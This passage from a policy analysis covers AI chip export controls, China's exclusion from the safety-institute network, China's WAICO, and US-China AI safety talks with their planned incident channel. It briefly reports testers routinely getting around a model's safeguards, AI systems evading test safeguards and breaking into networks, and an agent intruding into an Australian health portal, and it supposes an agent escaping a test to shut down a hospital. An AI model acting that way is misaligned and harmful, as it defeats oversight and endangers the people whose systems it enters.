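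Controls can make a country work harder while slowing its progress. In the contest example above, a control raises both the stakes and an outsider's costs, so the outsider may work harder and still get less computing power for its money. There is some sign of this extra effort in China. But racing also includes taking less care, and none of the company and patent studies examines whether Chinese developers tested their models less because of the controls.

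### Military AI

CSIS writes that the controls slowed China's "advanced military simulations" and other work that needs thousands of leading chips, but offers no evidence. The claim is plausible for simulations, which need supercomputers. It would not apply to a drone that recognises targets with a small model, because China's existing factories could probably supply the chips.

Some military uses may therefore have benefited from the growth in Chinese chip production, even if large simulations suffered. This remains a guess without data on what the Chinese armed forces bought. The studies of blacklisted companies' revenues and patents provide little evidence, because they do not separate military from civilian work.

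To show that the controls sped up China's military AI, researchers would need procurement records showing that the armed forces bought systems earlier, or in larger numbers, than they had planned. Internal Chinese documents citing the controls as a reason would be stronger evidence. A rise in military purchases after 2022 would not be enough by itself, because the programme may have been under way before the controls. The US government justified the October 2022 rules by arguing that China was already using advanced chips for military purposes.

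### Would tighter or looser controls make a difference now?

Some analysts want the United States to sell more to China. *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), by ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, argues that forcing American companies out would give Chinese companies greater scale. Sales that Nvidia loses to Huawei give Huawei money to spend on its next chip, and engineers who learn to program Huawei's chips make them easier for others to adopt.

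Bernstein expected Huawei to take 55 to 60 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026 if Washington barred the H200, the Nvidia chip whose export rules it relaxed in January 2026. With H200 sales, it expected 45 to 48 percent. Bernstein also expects the market to grow by about 50 percent a year on average. If it grew that much in 2026, Huawei's sales would still rise by about 70 to 80 percent with competition from Nvidia, and would slightly more than double without it.

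Loosening the controls has had little effect so far, largely because Beijing has limited purchases. Chinese companies now need government approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and CSIS reports that officials have discouraged purchases "unless absolutely necessary". Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 percent in the first half of 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing had switched to encouraging chips from Huawei and other domestic makers by the time Washington agreed to allow sales. A licence also doesn't remove the fear of a cut-off, since Washington can change its mind, as it did over the H20.

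Supporters of tighter controls can argue that if Beijing is already determined to replace American chips, further controls can't provoke it much more but can still make the task harder. Albertson and colleagues take their results as a sign that the Entity List is valuable, because blacklisted companies found few ways round it. Chipmaking machines look like the best target because, as CSIS points out, they are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain, whereas chips are small enough to smuggle. SMIC hopes to increase its output of advanced chips fivefold in two years, and any foreign machine it can't get makes that harder. Washington would again need its allies' help, since ASML sold China machines for years after American firms had to stop.

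Tighter equipment controls would also give Chinese toolmakers more of their home market, as happened between 2024 and 2025. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how soon the AI competition will be decided. People who think the next two or three years will be decisive have reason to favour tighter controls, because Chinese machines probably can't replace the best foreign ones that quickly. Those who expect the competition to last for decades have more reason to worry about the industry China builds in the meantime.

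## How do China and Russia respond to safety and standards work led without them?

Unlike chip controls, shared safety tests and standards take no goods away from outsiders. The hosts of the first large AI safety summit invited China, but the founders of the testing group that followed did not include it.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It invited China, arguing that talks about the dangers of advanced AI had to include the countries building it, and China signed the closing declaration alongside the United States and the European Union. But the invitation did not cover a second-day session where a smaller group of governments discussed how to test new models. Russia did not attend the summit.

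At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Neither China nor Russia was a member when it first met in San Francisco that November. The members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. According to TIME, they gave priority to testing large general-purpose models, assessing the risks of advanced systems, and managing synthetic content such as faked images.

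The network's members compare testing methods, run joint tests and write guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guide to good practice. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make results comparable, and how to get a model to show its full ability so that tests don't underrate it. Anyone can read it, so China's exclusion denies it a say in the drafting and a place in the joint tests, but not access to the published results.

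In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and adds that Britain took over as coordinator. The network still has the same ten members.

The ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves in their mission statement as technical organisations, and China had no single national institute of that kind at the time. That can't fully explain China's absence, because the founders also admitted "government mandated offices" that do such work, and Beijing could presumably have nominated one. Diplomacy clearly played a part in the choice of members. Italy and Germany had signed the network's founding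 document in Seoul, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in September that the last place would go to Kenya. The two close allies therefore had no seats of their own, although the European Union represents them.

Some Americans wanted to keep China from setting the rules. In a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". Schumer didn't choose the members, so his remark is weak evidence of why they chose one another. Security may also have been a reason to leave China out. The American institute chaired the network, and just before the meeting it announced that it would also lead a government taskforce, with the defence and energy departments, on AI's uses in nuclear, biological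 and cyber attacks. An institute with access to that work would have had to be careful about what it showed a Chinese counterpart.

### How Chinese scholars and officials described it

Two weeks before the network met, two scholars at Chinese universities discussed it in the state-owned China Daily (Li and Li, 2024, *Can't leave China out of AI*). They wrote that China's absence reflected an intention to keep its distance from "Global West-centric efforts to set global norms", not indifference to AI safety. Later in the article they insisted that China "must not be excluded" from setting those norms. They present the absence both as China's choice and as exclusion by others. They do not say whether Beijing had ever asked to join.

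Officials have mostly complained about exclusive clubs in general. At the United Nations in September 2025, China warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS reads as meaning the chip controls. He was treating safety forums and export controls as parts of one policy, roughly as Jervis would expect of an outsider that judges one arrangement by what the same governments do elsewhere.

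But Chinese officials made much the same complaint when they were invited. At the Bletchley summit, China's vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, told the other delegations that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. Being invited hadn't ended the complaint about access to the technology, so joining the network probably wouldn't have ended it either.

### What China built

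China has answered with institutions of its own. The oldest, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, can't be a response to the network, because Xi announced it two weeks before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the San Francisco meeting. He was speaking at a long-planned forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad, and the audience was largely from developing countries. The forum probably determined the date, though the initiative may also have been a reply to Washington's chip rules, which had just been tightened. China put the text forward again in November 2025 in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), written for a UN commission on technology and development.

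Exclusion explains China's own safety body better. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, three months after the network's first meeting. It links existing universities and laboratories and gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. The association looks more like a bid for admission, or at least recognition, than a rival project, because a government that had given up on joining Western-led safety work would have had little use for such a body.

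The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, is much larger. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Ten are African, including South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya. Twelve are Asian, including China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed at the end of July. The Chinese business outlet Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports 38 founding members by 9 November, when China announced that it was the first to ratify.

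No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out. Kenya is the only country on the July lists that also belongs to the safety institute network. (Some governments deal with both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica, a choice that belongs with the non-aligned states.)

WAICO's stated aims emphasise access at least as much as safety. According to the Kazakh government's public summary of the agreement, reproduced in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, the members are to narrow the technological gap between countries and work out common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. He also opposed putting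 one country's security above that of others, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports.

China seems to have founded WAICO more to win friends in developing countries than to make up for its exclusion from the network. Its training courses suggest the first aim, while the second should have made joint testing of dangerous models prominent. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called the organisation an answer to the Global South, meaning the world's poorer countries. CSIS thinks the Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership and gain goodwill while Washington withdraws, and the same motive fits WAICO. The United States had opposed all multilateral AI governance at the Security Council in September 2025, so by the time WAICO took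 shape, China was also filling a gap that Washington had left.

Governments also want help with capacity-building. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its Geneva dialogue in July 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that offers training would have found members even if China had been invited to San Francisco.

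Some WAICO members bring their own grievances to it. At its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian foreign ministry official said that technological restrictions and unilateral coercive measures widen the gap between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. He also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a war that killed 168 pupils at an Iranian school, although WAICO's remit is civilian.

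In Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their ability to evaluate large models. This initiative resembles the network's work more closely than WAICO does, though it drew less attention. It is also easier to explain as a response to exclusion, because it offers foreign testers the cooperation that China lacks in the network.

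None of these responses is a form of racing. China responded to the network by setting up more forums for discussing safety, rather than by testing its models less or refusing to discuss safety. That fits the fact that the network did not cause any Chinese company to lose chips or customers.

### Military rules written by others

The United States has also led work on rules for military AI. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, it proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding list of practices such as legal reviews, realistic testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, many of them American allies, but China and Russia had not.

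Any state may endorse the declaration, so China and Russia are outside by choice, though neither helped to write it. At The Hague, China's representative urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to work through the United Nations. He objected to the forum and to American motives. Yet China endorsed a different text at the same summit, a general call to action from the Dutch and South Korean hosts. It then declined to endorse the more detailed version that followed in Seoul in 2024. The hosts had not changed, so China was probably avoiding the commitments rather than objecting to the countries leading the work.

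China did accept one specific limit in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington had put a similar principle in its first draft of the declaration and later removed it. China stayed out of that American declaration but accepted the principle in an agreement between equals. One case can't establish that China's role in writing the agreement made the difference, but it suggests that Beijing will sometimes accept limits it helped to negotiate.

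Russia, which the hosts had not invited to The Hague, wants to keep discussion of military AI in a Geneva expert group that works on autonomous weapons under a UN convention. Decisions there need consensus, so Russia can block them. It also argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In 2024 Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Exclusion can't explain its opposition, because Russia had the same vote in the Assembly as every other state. A wish to develop its own weapons without restrictions explains it better.

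### Russia and dependence on foreign AI

Russia's main public complaint is about dependence on foreign AI. President Vladimir Putin told a Moscow conference in November 2023 that a foreign monopoly on AI in Russia would be unacceptable and dangerous. He objected that Western models learn from selective data and neglect Russian culture, a problem that shared safety tests would not fix. Western sanctions had by then cut Russia off from legal supplies of advanced chips, so it also had a practical reason to worry about foreign suppliers.

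Russia has looked for partners among the BRICS states, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. In December 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance to link research and business associations from BRICS and other interested countries. BRICS leaders issued a joint statement on AI governance in July 2025, which gave the United Nations the central role. But BRICS members don't always act together. Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026 along with China and Russia, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates don't appear on that month's lists of signatories.

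The Russian government accepted the WAICO agreement in November 2026. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had called AI a further field of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) adds that Russia also promotes its views in the UN dialogue, BRICS and other regional groups. Russia therefore doesn't rely on WAICO alone, but WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and China is far ahead of the other members in AI. Joining fits a wish to avoid dependence on foreigners only if Russia's fear is specifically of depending on Western ones.

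### Ten members or everyone?

Small groups can share sensitive information that large ones can't. In the week of the San Francisco meeting, the American and British institutes published early results from their joint tests of an Anthropic model, and reported that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Publishing that finding does little harm, but the exact methods would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model, so the two institutes had to trust each other with them. Canada's institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold test data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and details of how to defeat safeguards.

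Like-minded states can also agree on what to work on. If most governments in a global body want training and infrastructure first, a group that measures dangerous AI abilities will struggle to get time on that body's agenda. The argument that a small group works faster is weaker, because even with ten friendly members, the network took more than a year and a half to finish its first guide.

The case for including China is that its companies build some of the leading AI systems. On the day the network's members first met, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's best at step-by-step reasoning. The network can test a Chinese model once its weights are public, but it can't make a Chinese developer test one before release. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed that members seek consensus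 on companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities. Such a consensus would protect people less if China, one of the two leading AI countries, had no part in it and ignored it.

Companies and researchers can still take part in safety work when their government is left out. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, joined American and European companies in making safety commitments in Seoul. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety since 2017. This contact gives China some of what it misses by being outside the network, but researchers can't make commitments on their government's behalf.

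### What rivals can share without helping each other

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the risk of joint safety work between rivals depends on the topic, and they name four ways it could go wrong.

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it better behaved but also more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up, through the results themselves or through the people and equipment that the project brings within reach.
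- It could expose secrets. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to draw on knowledge about biological weapons.
- It could give one side an opening for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both will use.

They conclude that verification and shared protocols may be the best topics for rivals to cooperate on. Verification means checking another party's claims about its AI, ideally without seeing the system's secrets. Shared protocols are agreed procedures for safety work. Their analysis covers only the risks of cooperation, not how much each kind would improve safety, so a topic could be safe to share and still achieve little.

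Governments have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States also benefited if Soviet weapons were less likely to go off by mistake.

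By these criteria, the network's members could invite China to join part of their work without much danger. Their guide to good practice is close to what Bucknall and colleagues mean by a protocol, and it is already public, so Chinese experts could help write the next one without learning many secrets. The members have a much stronger reason to keep joint tests for biological and cyber threats among themselves. The 2023 Bletchley summit combined the two approaches, with a declaration open to China and a smaller meeting on testing that excluded it, and China still signed the declaration.

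## How do other states read the safety talks between the United States and China?

China is outside the network that tests advanced models, but its safety talks with the United States exclude every other state, including America's closest allies. American officials have described more agreements than the two governments have written down, so the excluded states have to react partly to written agreements and partly to officials' accounts.

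### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi opened the way for talks at their November 2023 meeting in California, and their officials held the first formal round on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the round's poor results on who attended. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

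Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The White House included the pledge in its statement, and the Chinese government echoed it in its own summary, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement. Neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the pledge, but this is doubtful because Asia Financial reports that those talks were not thought to have covered decisions about nuclear weapons.

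The governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing that May, they agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, but the Chinese announcement included no agenda. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during wider trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. The Washington summit followed within days.

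| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing known | First formal talks on AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written in each government's own account, but not a formal agreement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Both governments confirmed it, with few details |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments announced it in writing |
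| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that involve AI | Bessent reported it; no written statement includes it |

The incident channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November. InfoCom noted that the White House had given no date for opening it, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and also expected to compare ways of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen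 after an alert.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings.

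The Shenzhen pledge is weaker still. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes it, so other governments have only Bessent's account, and his wording changed during a single interview. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that a human must be involved before any major operation begins. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, but the last might not. The difference matters because the U.S. defence secretary had announced plans in September for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, without mentioning the military.

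### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, a day after the New York talks, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on the edge of the UN General Assembly. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the names of 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. They make three demands:

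- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, test every frontier model before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

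The 20 countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. The statement stayed open to others, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Russia, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement, but it is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds.

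There is little evidence that the Call is a protest against the US-China talks. The signatories never mention the talks, and they welcome "recently launched initiatives" for managing the risks. They say they are concerned because AI systems had got around test safeguards and broken into real computer networks. They published the Call before the Washington summit, so it can't be a response to what the two presidents agreed there. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation.

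The signatories also did not form a bloc against either power. Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa had joined China's WAICO two months earlier, while Germany and the Netherlands belong to the American-led Pax Silica. Their aims overlap with the talks, though. Washington and Beijing plan to warn each other privately about serious incidents, and the signatories want governments to share such reports more widely. The Call is best understood as a request for a say in decisions the two leading states might otherwise make alone.

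### What other governments have said

The clearest official response to the talks came from India. On 7 October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, a senior official at the technology ministry and chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, referred to the Washington summit and said that India and other countries should take part in the consultations that produce AI safety rules. He didn't call the talks hostile to India or say they should stop. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that he also gave recent attacks by AI agents as a reason for having proper rules. He was speaking at an industry conference, so his remarks carry less weight than a cabinet decision or a foreign ministry statement. But they fit what a more senior figure had said in July. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told the UN's Geneva dialogue that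 the United Nations was the right place to build consensus on AI (*India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, IANS, 2026).

European governments have said little in public about the AI talks, but a good deal about being left out of other decisions. On the day Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, a European Commission spokesman declined to assess their joint declaration but defended the International Criminal Court, which the three had criticised. None of the Commission's answers reported in Fakti's *Brussels Does Not Comment on Trump’s Friendships* concerned AI. The same day, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany insisted that Europe must have a part in any settlement on Ukraine, according to Fakti's *After Xi’s “Banquet*. Their remarks are good evidence that European leaders fear deals between great powers, but not that they fear the incident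 channel.

In the Gulf, the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call. Neither government seems to have commented publicly on the US-China talks, so the signatures are the only official evidence of their views, and they show that both want wider oversight. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, notes that the text doesn't explain why Washington and Beijing are absent, and the ministers didn't complain about their absence in it.

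Russia has reacted more like a state that has gained some access to the talks than like one shut out of them. Putin told reporters on 19 November that he, Trump and Xi had discussed the threats from AI at their three-way meeting, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, a Russian parliamentary newspaper. He also promoted Russian AI rather than airing a grievance, claiming that Russia had "global advantages" in the field, partly because of its energy supplies, and offering to share Russian technology with partners (TASS's *Russia has global advantages in AI development sphere*). A week later he told a Moscow AI conference that international cooperation on using AI had been a focus of the wider Shenzhen summit, according to Prime, RIA Novosti's sister agency.

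The three-way meeting did not make Russia a member of the AI dialogue or the incident channel. It is unclear whether the joint declaration covers AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, but Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describe the declaration at some length without listing AI among its contents. Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not force anyone to comply.

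The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, which reflects a concern common to many poorer states. Its signatories want to manage the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also aim to give every region access to expertise. Singh asked for something similar in Geneva, when he said that developing countries could take a meaningful part in governance only if they first closed their gaps in capacity. A hotline between Washington and Beijing neither helps nor harms such countries, which may be why few of their leaders have spoken about it.

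### Do the talks need more members?

Commentators have been much more outspoken than governments. Some think the talks make everyone safer, including states that have no part in them. They mainly worry that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke out of a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, for example, a quick and credible warning from Washington could prevent a conflict that would hurt many other countries too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the Chinese scholars whose views aisafetychina collected, shares this worry and recommends a mechanism for communicating about incidents.

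The Indian foreign policy scholar C. Raja Mohan similarly argues in *AI is now a great-power game* that Delhi should welcome any US-China agreement that reduces the dangers of AI. He points out that Washington and Moscow made rules to limit their common nuclear risks while they competed. But he adds that those rules also affected the rest of the world, so his support is qualified.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, offer a different reason to keep the talks small. They want specialists from the two governments to compare tests and safeguards without trading concessions, and they would leave export controls off the agenda. If the talks work this way, the two governments decide nothing for other states, so those states lose little by being absent. MacCarthy and Schonander think the exchange could later grow into a wider network.

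Other commentators expect the two powers to write rules that other countries will have to accept. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, gives the most specific version of this argument. It argues that the incident channel can't work until the two governments define an "incident" and a "capability threshold". If they agree on those definitions by themselves, they may later present them to other countries as already settled. This would be a milder form of what diplomats call a condominium, the joint management of a field by two dominant powers, which many governments feared during the Cold War.

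How the United States and China define a reportable incident could matter a great deal to other states. Triolo suggests that the two sides might report any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects them to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. A similar intrusion in China would probably count under Triolo's definition, but might not under Chan's if the agent only read files. Because this intrusion happened in Australia, neither definition would oblige anyone to tell the Australian government. The channel may lower the risk of a war between the United States and China, which helps Australia too, but it gives Australia no warning of accidents within its own borders.

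European commentators raise a related worry about being left out. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi* summarizes a column by Bloomberg's Lionel Laurent, who thinks the European Union could end up merely applying others' rules if Washington and Beijing ever agree on how fast to develop AI. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* objects that the rest of the world "is not part of the conversation". In TIME's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) extends this complaint to how companies build and test AI, as well as how governments regulate it.

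For now, the fear of joint rule looks premature. The two governments could not agree on a name for the technology, let alone a threshold. Outsiders have some reason for concern, because Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" and would work on them together. But he has also promised to oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI, and he told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another scholar in aisafetychina's collection, warns that Beijing would not passively accept American definitions of risk. The Tribune's commentator concedes that competition for markets may keep the two from colluding.

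After the Beijing summit in May, ORF Middle East, a research institute that works on the Gulf, raised the more immediate concern that Washington and Beijing agree on too little. Its researchers thought the two governments had postponed the hard questions about testing and safety, so rules would emerge "by default rather than by agreement". Countries that depend on American or Chinese models would then have to accept whatever the developers happened to do.

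If the two governments agree on a definition and use it only to decide when to call each other, other states have little to object to. The second group of commentators would have a much better case if either government began to insist on it in trade agreements, in standards bodies or as a condition of access to models.

### What China has promised about the United Nations

Beijing has tried to reassure other countries. On 28 September 2026 a correspondent for the Turkish news agency Anadolu asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the new dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo described it as a step towards AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI.

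This answer committed China to nothing new. China had called for a central UN role long before the dialogue existed, and Guo didn't promise to report on the talks to the United Nations or seek its approval for any agreement they produced. Still, other governments can quote the assurance if Beijing later tries to settle rules with Washington alone. The Trump administration, which is hostile to global regulation, has offered no comparable assurance.

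Chinese scholars don't all agree about the role of other countries. Cai says that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers and must include the poorer countries. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank in Beijing, argue instead that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules. Both views are compatible with Guo's statement, since two countries could lead while the United Nations formally presides. An outsider who reads only the official line can't tell which of them Chinese negotiators find more persuasive. (Some Chinese experts also want to extend parts of the talks to other states, which raises the separate question of whether openness changes outsiders' responses.)

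### Has any state raced because of the talks?

There is no public evidence that any government has developed AI faster, or tested it less, because of the US-China safety talks. Governments have mostly asked to be included, as in Shrivastava's speech and, more loosely, the Call.

There is less evidence of new coalitions than the commentary suggests. The signatories of the Call share a text but no budget, secretariat or joint research programme. ORF Middle East's researchers proposed that India and the Gulf states form a "third pole" in AI, but they were responding to chip exports rather than the safety talks. Washington had just cleared sales of powerful Nvidia chips to large Chinese companies, so countries that had aligned themselves with American export policy might wonder what they had gained. WAICO is not a response by excluded states either, because it was founded by China, which is a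 party to the talks.

Some governments outside the talks want stronger AI of their own, but they don't cite the talks as the reason. EU leaders held their first joint discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Beforehand, Malgorzata Nikowska, a head of unit in the European Commission's AI Office, said that Europe could not give up its ambition to build frontier models, because its sovereignty and competitiveness were at stake. According to Mitk.am, an Armenian news site, European officials and companies had had trouble getting access to the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The talks did not cause that problem. Before the meeting, officials also had no agreed plan for building frontier models in Europe.

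Russia has taken a more concrete step. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that Putin ordered the government to organise the collection of scientific and technical data for training "sovereign" Russian models. But he had complained of dependence on foreign AI in 2023, before the Geneva talks, and the newspaper does not connect his order with the US-China talks. In India, Shrivastava mentioned 13 projects for safe and trusted AI, which is close to the opposite of racing. The Indian Express commentary *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities* urges India to build more AI at home, but its main example of the danger of not doing so is an export restriction that briefly cut off foreign access to leading American models in June.

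It is unsurprising that the talks haven't made other states race. In the contest example above, an outsider may try harder if the leaders slow down or if it has more to lose. Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to slow its companies, and the dialogue doesn't restrict what anyone else may buy or build. An agreement to limit frontier development could lead outsiders to race because it would slow the leaders.

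Two months is also too little time to judge the September agreement, and any order to test AI less carefully might well stay secret.

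## How do allies and non-aligned states respond to graded access and rival coalitions?

American rules on chips and models sometimes take access away from other states, even friendly ones, while the US-China safety talks take nothing from them. Since January 2025, the United States has announced and then withdrawn caps on friendly countries' chip purchases, temporarily cut off their access to two leading models, and told the members of its own coalition not to join China's.

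### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced American AI chips most countries could buy. The administration aimed to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the most powerful data centres in the United States and allied states.

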